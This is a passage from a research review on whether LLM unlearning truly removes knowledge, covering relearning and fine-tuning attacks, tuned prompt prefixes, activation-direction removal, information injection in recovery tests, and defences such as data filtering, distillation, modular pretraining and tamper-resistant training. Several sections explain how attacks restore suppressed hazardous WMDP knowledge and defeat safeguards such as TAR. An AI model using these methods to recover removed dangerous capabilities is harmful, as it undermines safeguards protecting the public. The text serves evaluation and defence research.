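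$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

Changing "born in Oslo" to "born in Rome" replaces four of the twelve characters, so the similarity is 0.67. The set with the same wording had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, and the set about the same authors had an average of 0.23.

After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, training on the set with the same wording but other people's names recovered more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few steps on other people's names brought the forgotten names back, while training on questions about the same authors recovered nothing, even though only those questions contained the forgotten names.

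Every answer begins with something like "The full name of the author is" and ends with a name. Yoon and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the shared opening and to the name, and found that unlearning mostly suppressed the opening. This explains why retraining the model to write the opening, with any author's name, also brings back the forgotten names.

If this is right, rewording the forget set before unlearning should help, because the method would no longer have a single opening to suppress. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions, which lowered their similarity to the retraining set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, the same retraining recovered no names, and the model retained more of what it was meant to keep.

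TOFU fits this explanation unusually well because its questions follow fixed patterns. WMDP's forget set for biology, by contrast, consists of scientific papers, and the three BLUR sets for WMDP scored only 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18 for similarity to the test questions. These differences are too small to settle much. The finding is therefore strongest for personal records and other material in a standard form. It also creates a problem for providers that offer fine-tuning, since a filter for forbidden topics would let through a list of other people's names.

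### The inhibitor hypothesis

In all these results, training a model on one thing brings back another. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because unlearning adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set at once. Retraining on any part of the set would switch off the inhibitor, and everything it suppressed would return.

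They tested this by trying to build several inhibitors instead of one. They divided the forget set into three groups, A, B and C. They first unlearned A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearned A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearned all three. If the hypothesis is right, the first stage creates an inhibitor for A alone, the second creates one for A and B, and the third creates one for all three groups. Retraining on B should then switch off the last two inhibitors, so C should come back but A should stay suppressed.

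In a simple classifier with two groups, retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93 per cent after ordinary unlearning, compared with 30 per cent after layered unlearning. Layering did not protect B against retraining on A. Qian and colleagues then applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, once in the ordinary way and once in layers, and retrained the models on either multiple-choice questions or raw documents. The table shows accuracy on WMDP questions from a group that the retraining left out.

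| Retrained on → tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, documents | Layered RMU, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| C → A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| C → B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| A → B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A → C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B → C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |

The multiple-choice results fit the prediction. Layering limited recovery when retraining used a later group and the test used an earlier one. It didn't help in the opposite direction, except at one point from A to B. The hypothesis also fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that hundreds of answers returned when they removed a single shared direction from a model's activations.

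The evidence is still indirect because the study did not locate an inhibitor inside the language model. With SimNPO, the protection was weaker and worked partly in both directions. In a small model of letter sequences, it worked fully in both. Qian and colleagues say the direction depends on the unlearning method, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Layering also takes more computation and careful tuning at each stage.

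The columns for documents show that a relearning test can miss knowledge a model still has. After retraining on questions from B, the layered model scored 31 per cent on A, low enough to suggest that most of A was gone. After retraining on documents from B, it scored 44 per cent, so the model had kept knowledge that the multiple-choice retraining had not recovered.

### What a relearning result has to state

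A figure such as "accuracy recovered to 50 per cent" means little without a description of the retraining, because at least five details of the retraining can change the result.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Training data, including its format and any overlap with the test | Documents recovered more than multiple-choice questions from RMU models, as Qian and colleagues found |
| Number of examples | Ten retain-set examples brought NPO to 52.7 per cent, and 1,000 restored the base model's level, according to Łucki and colleagues |
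| Number of steps, and when the score was taken | On TOFU, Hu and colleagues saw recovery decline after more than 40 steps |
| Learning rates tried | RepNoise, a method meant to resist retraining, failed once Deeb and Roger searched widely enough |
| Test questions, their format and the score from guessing | After RMU, Hu and colleagues recovered multiple-choice answers but not written completions |

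The base model should go through the same retraining, since practice with the question format may improve its score too. If a retain-only model exists, it should also go through this retraining.

*BLADE* (2026), which introduces a new unlearning method, describes its relearning test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. The test makes one pass over the TOFU forget set, and the paper gives the learning rate and random seed. It reports that relearning weakened both its own method and a recent competitor. This is hard to interpret because the forget set contains the answers, so the result is better evidence about the threat of relearning than about what was left in the weights. The test also uses only one learning rate, and an attacker might do better with another.

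### Newer methods

The 2024 results cover RMU, NPO, gradient ascent and closely related methods, and some later methods do better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied Deeb and Roger's test to Llama-3.1-8B. On the cybersecurity part of the reduced WMDP, the original model scored 57.6 per cent. RMU lowered this to 28.7, and retraining brought it back to 54.6. Their best combination of techniques lowered the score to 25.9 with almost no loss on MMLU, and retraining raised it to only 31.6. After the score expected from guessing is subtracted, the retrained model had about 20 per cent of the original model's knowledge, compared with 91 per cent for the retrained RMU model.

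Xiao and colleagues attribute the weakness of older methods to the directions in which they change a model's activations. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and very little along the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the shared directions, and so does retraining. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that $n$ steps of retraining undo is about

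$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has undone 90 per cent of a change along one direction, it has undone only about 2 per cent along another with a hundredth of the variance. Their method therefore directs unlearning towards the low-variance directions. On its own it helped little, leaving RMU at 53.9 per cent after retraining. Most of the improvement came from an earlier technique that removes the shared directions from each update, and theirs added about six points to it.

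Two other papers report progress on TOFU. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on the forget set and found that those unlearned with its method relearned more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, though faster than a model retrained without the data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained unlearned models on a random tenth of the forget set and did the same to the retain-only model. The model unlearned with a version of NPO that uses a different rule for updating the weights stayed close to the retain-only model throughout. Comparison with the retain-only model is more informative than a low score alone, but TOFU's facts, like the birthdays, come from fine-tuning and may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

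The cybersecurity result from Xiao and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, since Llama had learned those facts in its original training. But the result comes from the team that designed the method, and they retrained the model on the same kind of facts they tested. Retraining on raw documents would be a natural next attack, since it recovered so much after layered RMU.

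## When a recovery test supplies the answer itself

Tests that retrain or attack an unlearned model usually assume that any knowledge they recover was still in the model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrains models on 10 or 30 per cent of the forget set, tests them on the rest, and takes a significant recovery to mean that unlearning was incomplete. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) makes the same assumption. Most methods it tested brought accuracy on the forgotten data below 40 per cent (guessing gives about 35), and five rounds of retraining raised it to around 50. The paper concludes that these methods had masked the knowledge instead of erasing it.

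But a model can also improve because it learned something during the test. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) trains an unlearned image generator to copy the predictions of the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Even a generator that had lost everything would improve under this training, because the original supplies whatever is missing. Recovery therefore doesn't show that the unlearned model had retained anything, though the time it takes may be informative.

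Tests of language models usually supply much less of the answer, and it is hard to tell how much. Feng and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that evaluations can overstate the success of unlearning by using a question format that doesn't bring the knowledge out, or understate it by putting knowledge into the model and then counting it as recovered. The second error is called information injection, and the researchers looked for it in both retraining and prompting.

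### A model that had never seen the authors

The paper's retraining experiment used Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known TOFU's fictitious authors. The experiment turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten per author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although the paper describes the questions as being about different people. If Phi-1.5 had been an unlearned model, a relearning test would have counted this rise as recovered knowledge.

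Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU. For example, a model might learn from some authors that names correlate with birthplaces, and then guess correctly that somebody called Al-Kuwaiti comes from Kuwait. Phi-1.5 may also have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses toy models to show that learning a format produces an early improvement distinct from gaining a capability.

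A third explanation is that some held-out questions were about authors in the training data. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept each author's ten questions together. If they drew the 500 training questions at random from the 2,000, only about 11 of the 200 authors would have had no question in the training set. Whichever explanation is right, a rise in accuracy on TOFU doesn't by itself show that an unlearned model had kept anything. This problem is more with TOFU than with relearning tests in general, since relearning with Deeb and Roger's random birth years gave almost no help to a model that had never been trained on them.

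The format of the retraining data also affects how easily a model relearns. Feng and colleagues took one model unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and another unlearned with RMU on documents, and retrained each on retain-set material in both formats. The models tended to need fewer examples to relearn when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An evaluator who picks the matching format is using knowledge of the developer's method that an outside attacker may lack. The researchers treat the effect of format as evidence that retraining injects knowledge, but changing the format doesn't add any biological information. It seems more likely that the matching format makes existing knowledge easier to reach. If so, a test in a different format would miss some of that knowledge.

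### What a 100-token prefix can carry

Prompting seems less prone to this problem because it doesn't change the weights. Łucki and colleagues write that such attacks can reach only knowledge preserved in the weights. One of their attacks added the same 100-token string before every WMDP biology question and raised an RMU model's accuracy from 29.9 to 53.9 per cent.

Feng and colleagues counted how much information that string could hold. Choosing one of four answers takes 2 bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15. With roughly 1,300 questions and an accuracy of about 55 per cent,

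$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

The first figure is the amount of information needed to write down the recovered answers, and the second is the amount the string can hold. So the string itself could, in principle, contain the answers.

A more exact calculation makes their point stronger. Guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right, and a string that aims at 55 per cent accuracy may be wrong about any of the others. If all four answers are equally likely, the theoretical minimum per question is

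$$2 - h(0.55) - 0.45 \log_2 3 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits},$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. For 1,300 questions this comes to about 380 bits, a quarter of what the string can hold.

Capacity shows only that injection is possible. For it to happen, the answers also have to get into the string from somewhere. Let $U$ be the unlearned weights, $Y$ the right answers, $p$ the string, and $S$ everything other than $U$ that the attacker used to make it. Then the information about the answers that the string adds to the weights satisfies

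$$I(p;\, Y \mid U) \;\le\; \min\{1500,\; I(S;\, Y \mid U)\}.$$

An attacker who knows nothing about the answers can't put them in the string, however long it is. Łucki and colleagues tuned their string on six questions, whose answer letters amount to 12 bits. The 24-point gain means about 306 more correct answers, far more than 12 bits can specify one by one. But a general trick such as "choose the longest option" would fit into a few bits and could help with hundreds of questions if it happened to work on that benchmark.

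The search also used the original Zephyr-7B, adjusting the string so that the unlearned model's activations resembled the original's. The original model can answer many of the questions correctly, so $S$ contained more than six letters. The search compared the two models only on the six questions, so nothing in it favored encoding answers to the others, but the inequality no longer rules out that the string encodes them.

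A different attack in the same paper, which removes certain directions from the model's activations, provides better evidence. Łucki and colleagues computed these directions once using the original model and again using only the unlearned model, by comparing its activations on hazardous and ordinary text. The RMU model scored 64.9 per cent when the original model was used. When it was not, the score was 52.5 per cent with ordinary text from Wikipedia and 54.6 per cent with ordinary text from MMLU. The original model could not have supplied the answers in the second version, so RMU had very probably left much of the knowledge in the weights.

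### The demonstration with a known answer key

To support the bit count, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted. They used seven questions to tune a string on this model, then put the string before every test question they gave the base model, which had not had the extra training. The base model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent, or about 177 more correct answers.

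The first step requires the answer key, and anyone who has the key doesn't need the model to recite it. An attacker without the key can inject only general tricks and whatever they already know or can look up. If such an attacker pasted a page from a virology textbook into the prompt and the model answered from it, the answer would count as a recovery on the benchmark, but the attacker would have learned little that wasn't on the page. Evaluators are more likely to inject answers by accident, because they have the key and often tune their attacks on it.

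It is also unclear whether the string carried answers, because the paper reports no comparison string made without them. Llama may have encoded more biology than its score reflected, and a string tuned on the base model might have brought some of it out. Another useful comparison would be a string tuned on a copy of Llama that had overfitted to shuffled answers. If that string also raised accuracy to about 54 per cent, the answer key would not explain the rise. The experiment does show that a tuned string can raise the score of a model that has not undergone unlearning, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that the string reversed unlearning.

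### Controls for new learning

The most direct control is to run the whole recovery test on a retain-only model, with the same data, number of steps and questions. That model can't recover what it never learned, so its improvement shows how much of the answer the test itself supplies.

In an invented example, a company fine-tunes a model on its staff records and then has it unlearn the records of one 40-person department. To check the result, the company retrains the model on the records of 20 of those people and asks it 400 four-choice questions about the other 20.

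| Model | Accuracy before retraining (%) | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82 | 84 |
| Unlearned model | 27 | 52 |
| Retain-only model | 26 | 54 |

From the first two rows, unlearning seems to have failed. Records of other people brought back 25 points, nearly half of what the model had lost. But the retain-only model gained 28 points from the same retraining. People in one department share an office, a manager and working hours, so 20 records reveal a good deal about the other 20. If $b$, $u$ and $r$ are the scores of the base, unlearned and retain-only models after retraining, an estimate of the share of the knowledge that the unlearned model kept is

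$$\frac{u - r}{b - r} = \frac{52 - 54}{84 - 54} \approx -0.07,$$

which is no detectable share at all. With 400 questions, the difference between two such scores is uncertain by about 7 points either way. The true excess could therefore be as high as 5 points, or a sixth of the knowledge, and a careful company would ask more questions before telling its staff that their records were gone.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, ran this control on image generators. After unlearning on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the model relearned the forgotten images more slowly than a model retrained without them. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, it relearned them faster, which suggests that the weights still encoded them. Mandal and Gottwald take the slower relearning on MNIST as a sign of success, but a model that had never seen the digit should learn it at about the same speed as the retrained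 one. The method may have removed the digit and also left the model harder to train.

Similar average scores can also hide a leak about one person, as with TOFU's forget quality. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the unlearned and retrained models on each sample. They find that querying the unlearned model alone is not enough to judge how closely it matches a retrained one. They also developed an attack that looks for traces of individual samples. When a model had been unlearned with a method based on gradient ascent, the attack detected up to 54 per cent of targeted seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Earlier evaluations had underestimated such leaks because they relied on average scores.

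Independent facts like those in Deeb and Roger's test are the best substitute when nobody can train a retain-only model, as with WMDP, but they are hard to find in real data. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* points out that a fact presumed forgotten may persist through information correlated with it. A model that has lost someone's nationality could infer it from her birthplace and her parents' nationalities. If the retraining data contain those details, the test itself has supplied the information needed to infer the answer.

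### Comparing learning curves

Researchers can also compare how quickly models relearn, but only if the models start from about the same accuracy. Xiao and colleagues note that a gain after retraining is hard to interpret when one method lowered the score further than another. They therefore saved each model after every pass through the unlearning data, retrained all the saved versions, and compared pairs with nearly the same accuracy on the forget set. Models unlearned with their addition to a base method still recovered less than models unlearned with the base method alone, so a lower starting point did not explain the advantage.

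A flat relearning curve may also mean that the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. After modest retraining, the RMU version regained 27 points of accuracy on WMDP, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, so their relearning curves alone would have made them look the most thoroughly unlearned. Retraining a model on an unrelated skill that the developer wanted to keep would show whether it can still learn.

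Donoway and colleagues propose a way to express a learning curve in bits. A model that gives the right answer probability $P$ has a loss of $-\log_2 P$ bits on that question. Let $\ell_i$ be its loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L$ the final model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

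Excess description length (EDL) measures how much the training data taught the model that also helps it predict new examples. Suppose two models start by giving each of four answers a probability of 0.25, a loss of 2 bits, and end by giving the right answer a probability of 0.9, a loss of 0.15 bits. If the first model reaches that loss after one example, its EDL is about 1.8 bits. If the second improves steadily over 100 examples, its EDL is about 93 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, even though both finish with the same score.

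*Bits That Count* reports this pattern across several model families and kinds of task, including arithmetic and science questions. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and a single example was often enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as the 100-token string. These experiments tested abilities that models had but did not show, rather than knowledge someone had tried to remove, so the same thresholds may not apply after unlearning.

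EDL also doesn't detect memorisation of unrelated facts. Training on random birth years gives a value near zero even if the model memorises them all, because one person's birth year doesn't help it predict another's. If a recovery test uses the same questions for training and testing, the training could therefore supply all the answers while EDL stays close to zero. Evaluators have to prevent this by testing on questions they left out of the training data.

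### An injection budget and a strict bar

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state an injection budget, a limit on how much information an attack may put into the model. They admit that their measures, counting bits and checking for improvement on held-out questions, are rough. The bit count is the weaker of the two because a budget based on string length would treat 100 tokens tuned on the full answer key the same as 100 tokens tuned on six questions, although only the first could contain hundreds of answers. A useful budget would also list what the evaluator used to make the attack, including any model that still had the knowledge.

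Their second recommendation, a table of leakage across answer formats, would also help identify injection. If a string has taught the model only which letters to choose, the gain should appear in the letter column but not in the written answers. A gain in every column would be harder to explain this way, though it could still come from correlated facts in the retraining data.

They also suggest using tests for memorization as a strict bar. One such test, the adversarial compression ratio, looks for the shortest string $x^*$ that makes the model write a given text $y$:

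$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

with both lengths in tokens. If ten tokens bring out a 40-token passage, the ratio is 4 and most of the passage must have come from the model. Feng and colleagues would count unlearning as a failure if a training text passed such a test, but would draw no conclusion from a text that didn't. When they searched for strings to add to the WMDP biology questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the base Zephyr-7B, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. On chemistry, which none of the methods had targeted, the median was 1.67 both before and after RMU.

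The test is less strict for short answers than it seems. A single token carries about 15 bits, enough to pick one of 32,000 answers. If one token brings out a two-token answer, the ratio of answer length to prompt length is 2, but the token may have worked as a hint, producing the answer in a model that didn't contain the fact. The test is convincing for long passages, such as a page of a novel or a medical record, but for an answer as short as the name of a laboratory animal, it needs the same comparison as the other tests with a model never trained on the material.

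Where a model's final capability came from matters even to a defender worried about weapons, who may care only about the capability itself, because the source affects the resources an attack requires. A safety claim therefore has to specify the attacker's resources. Donoway and colleagues note that someone with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. The source also affects what the developer should do next. If a retain-only model becomes just as dangerous after the same retraining, further unlearning is unlikely to help, and the developer has to restrict who can retrain the model or keep the weights private.

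## Comparison with models that never learned the material

No unlearning method can make relearning impossible in a model that still works. Someone with the weights and a stack of virology papers can train the model on them whether or not it ever knew any virology. The natural yardstick is therefore the cost of teaching the subject to a model that never learned it. Let $C_U(s)$ be the least training that brings the unlearned model to score $s$, and $C_R(s)$ the least that brings the retain-only model to the same score. The comparison is then

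$$\rho(s) = \frac{C_U(s)}{C_R(s)} .$$

If the unlearned model reaches 50 per cent on WMDP after 20 training steps and the retain-only model needs 2,000, the ratio $\rho$ is 0.01, and much of the knowledge must still have been in the unlearned model's weights. Removing knowledge can raise the ratio to about 1 at most. A higher ratio means the method has also made the model hard to train, which an attacker could get around by starting from a different public model. Both step counts come from the best attacks anyone has tried, so a better attack can lower either one.

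To measure $C_R$ for WMDP, somebody has to train a language model from scratch without the hazardous biology.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data, along with a baseline model on unfiltered data. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more specialised and higher-quality text.

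Their filter had two stages. First, another language model compiled a list of key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and the filter kept training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the pretraining data. Second, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, screened the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining data and 9 per cent of the later data. The "weak" filter did the same to the pretraining data but used the classifier on the later data, where it removed only 5 per cent. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation that training did.

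The filtered models scored at chance on the WMDP biology questions when they had to produce the answer's text instead of choosing from a list, and their general abilities outside biology did not noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by retraining them on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected after training. Those comparison models used circuit breaking, the extension of RMU, with and without additional training against attacks on the model's activations.

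Training on ordinary Wikipedia text is a milder attack that gives clearer evidence about what the weights contained. It quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught either model the answers, so the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge.

Testers can also use the filtered models to check for information injection. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 questions to tune an attack that alters a model's activations. The attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in multiple-choice tests, but it failed when the models had to supply the answer's text. The researchers suspect that it taught the models general tricks for choosing among four options. A tester who had run only the multiple-choice version on an unlearned model might have reported that the attack recovered knowledge.

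Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05 per cent of the tokens these models were trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that the budget "is not a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect the bottleneck to be good training data rather than computing, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. This probably overstates the attacker's expense, because that figure includes test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. But dangerous material may be harder to obtain than the proxy documents in WMDP.

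Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, but no model withstood an attack that combined the abstract with fine-tuning.

The result also applies to facts more than to behaviour. When O'Brien and colleagues examined models whose developers had filtered out toxic text, they found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that a model needs precise knowledge from a small part of its training data to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be abusive. Their own models were small by current standards and had not been trained to follow instructions, so it is uncertain how much resistance filtering would give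 a larger model that learns more from each document.

### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

A developer who has already trained a model on everything can't filter the data afterwards. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to bring such a model close to a retain-only model, which is trained only on the data left after filtering. They first tested whether a model that behaves exactly like the retain-only model also lacks the same knowledge.

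Lee and colleagues trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the difference between the two was close to zero. The bilingual model had forgotten Korean perfectly, judging by its outputs. But when both models were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model did. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as fast as the English-only model. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

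This is a serious problem for any test based on outputs, including TOFU's forget quality. The bilingual model would have passed a perfect version of that test while its weights still held much of what it needed for Korean. It also suggests a remedy, because the model with random starting weights had copied the behaviour without the hidden knowledge:

1. Unlearn the material with an ordinary method. The one that worked best here, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens when it reads forget-set text.
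2. Create a second model of the same design with random weights.
3. Train the second model to reproduce the unlearned model's probabilities on unlabelled text. This kind of copying is called distillation.

The copy learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it does not acquire knowledge that never affects them. In several of the experiments, the copies relearned almost as slowly as the filtered model. Results were worse when the initial unlearning had worked poorly. In arithmetic, RMU left 6.8 per cent accuracy on multiplication and division and reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62 per cent. The corresponding figures for MaxEnt were 1.3 and 80 per cent. The copy made from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the one made from the MaxEnt model.

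Training a copy from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged version of the unlearned model. They call this method UNDO, for unlearn, noise, distill on outputs. The starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N ,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights, $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model disappears and $\beta$ scales the noise. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1 the copy starts from random weights. Distillation then repairs the damage until the copy has regained 95 per cent of the unlearned model's performance on the retain set, or has gone once through the pretraining data.

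To compare the result with filtering, they retrained each model on the forget set and measured its performance $P$ there. Their measure of robustness is

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}} ,$$

which is 0 if UNDO adds nothing to ordinary unlearning and 1 if it equals a model trained on perfectly filtered data. More noise raised both the robustness and the cost. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining would take, and it required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

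English and Korean are much easier to separate than hazardous virology and the rest of biology, so these results show what distillation can do under favourable conditions. On WMDP, where Lee and colleagues used the public model Gemma-2-2B, they had no filtered version to compare with. UNDO made the unlearned models relearn more slowly, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. Their distillation text equalled 0.015 per cent of Gemma's original training data, compared with 20 to 35 per cent in the smaller experiments. Their explanation is reasonable, but confirming it would require a longer run.

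### Distance from the original weights

Starting from damaged weights moves the model a long way from the original. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) found that this distance helps predict how well a model resists relearning. They studied image classifiers that must forget particular training pictures. After unlearning, the classifiers labelled about half of the forgotten pictures correctly, as did a classifier retrained without them. Further training on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures, raised the unlearned classifiers' accuracy on those pictures to nearly 100 per cent, while the retrained classifier stayed at 50 per cent.

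Two measurements predicted which models would resist. One was the ordinary distance between the weights before and after unlearning, $\lVert \theta_U - \theta \rVert_2$. The other was linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models that lie on a straight line between the two:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta + t\,\theta_U, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

If the models along the line between the original and unlearned models all perform well, the two are connected, and retraining can easily return to the original. Siddiqui and colleagues used this idea to design methods that push the weights away from their original values, and report that these methods resist retraining better than earlier ones. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* takes a related approach, repeatedly mixing the weights with new random ones.

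The distance that unlearning moves the weights is a useful warning sign because it is quick to measure and requires no attack on the model. If the weights have barely moved, as with the RMU model that regained its TOFU biographies after compression, a developer should expect that the knowledge could return. A large distance is weaker evidence, because weights can move without any loss of knowledge. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not what the model computes. A developer who optimised for distance alone might therefore increase it without removing knowledge. The evidence also comes from image classifiers, and knowledge of hazardous biology in a language model may behave differently.

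### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering produces a single model, so a company that wanted to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory but not to the public would have to train two. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a way to provide both versions from one training run. The researchers, mainly from AE Studio and Anthropic, call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM.

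GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into groups, one for each hazardous subject. The model trains normally on general text. When it trains on a virology paper, it can use all its stored knowledge to predict the next word, but the training procedure freezes the general weights and changes only the virology neurons. Virology knowledge therefore collects in those neurons, which the developer can delete later. With four subjects, each either on or off, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model.

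Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports three sets of experiments. In the first, a small model learned children's stories labelled by topic, and deleting a topic's neurons gave almost the same performance as training without that topic. The second used web text, computer code and scientific papers, with separate neurons for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a group of neurons removed the ability about as well as filtering the material out of the training data, and did not harm general performance. When the researchers retrained the reduced model on a small amount of hostile data, it was about as resistant to relearning as a filtered model, whereas a model that had undergone unlearning after training soon regained the ability. The third repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.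 The method, called GRAM, matched filtering at every size, and recovering the removed ability became relatively harder as the models grew.

The trend with size is encouraging because filtering and unlearning studies mostly test small models. But the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone carry out a task, and results for "a small amount" of hostile data don't show what a patient attacker could achieve. Anthropic had not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and was unsure whether it ever would. It also warned that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate.

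### TAR and its re-test

Tampering attack resistance, or TAR, tries to make a trained model resist attack without new pretraining. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin by scrambling the model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. They then simulate fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps and adjust the weights so that the model would still do badly on hazardous text after each attack. In simplified form, the training minimises

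$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) .$$

The first term is small when the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text are close to uniform, and the second is small when the model keeps its general abilities.

The main results are averages over 26 attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 70.5 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. The TAR model scored 28.1 before the attacks and 35.2 after them, while the RMU model went from 31.2 to 64.9. TAR also lowered the general knowledge score from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent.

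An average across attacks is the wrong summary of a defence, because an attacker can choose which attack to use. Tamirisa and colleagues publish the result of each attack separately. Six of the 26 attacks raised the TAR model's score above 50 per cent. The most successful raised it to 68 per cent, almost the score of the undefended model, so an attacker who tried all 26 would have got past TAR.

An earlier version of the paper had claimed resistance to thousands of training steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the original attacks on the published model, using the original code. They ran each attack five times, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The original figures, near chance for two attacks and about 45 per cent for the third, fell within the range of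 the new results, but the highest result for each attack exceeded 60 per cent.

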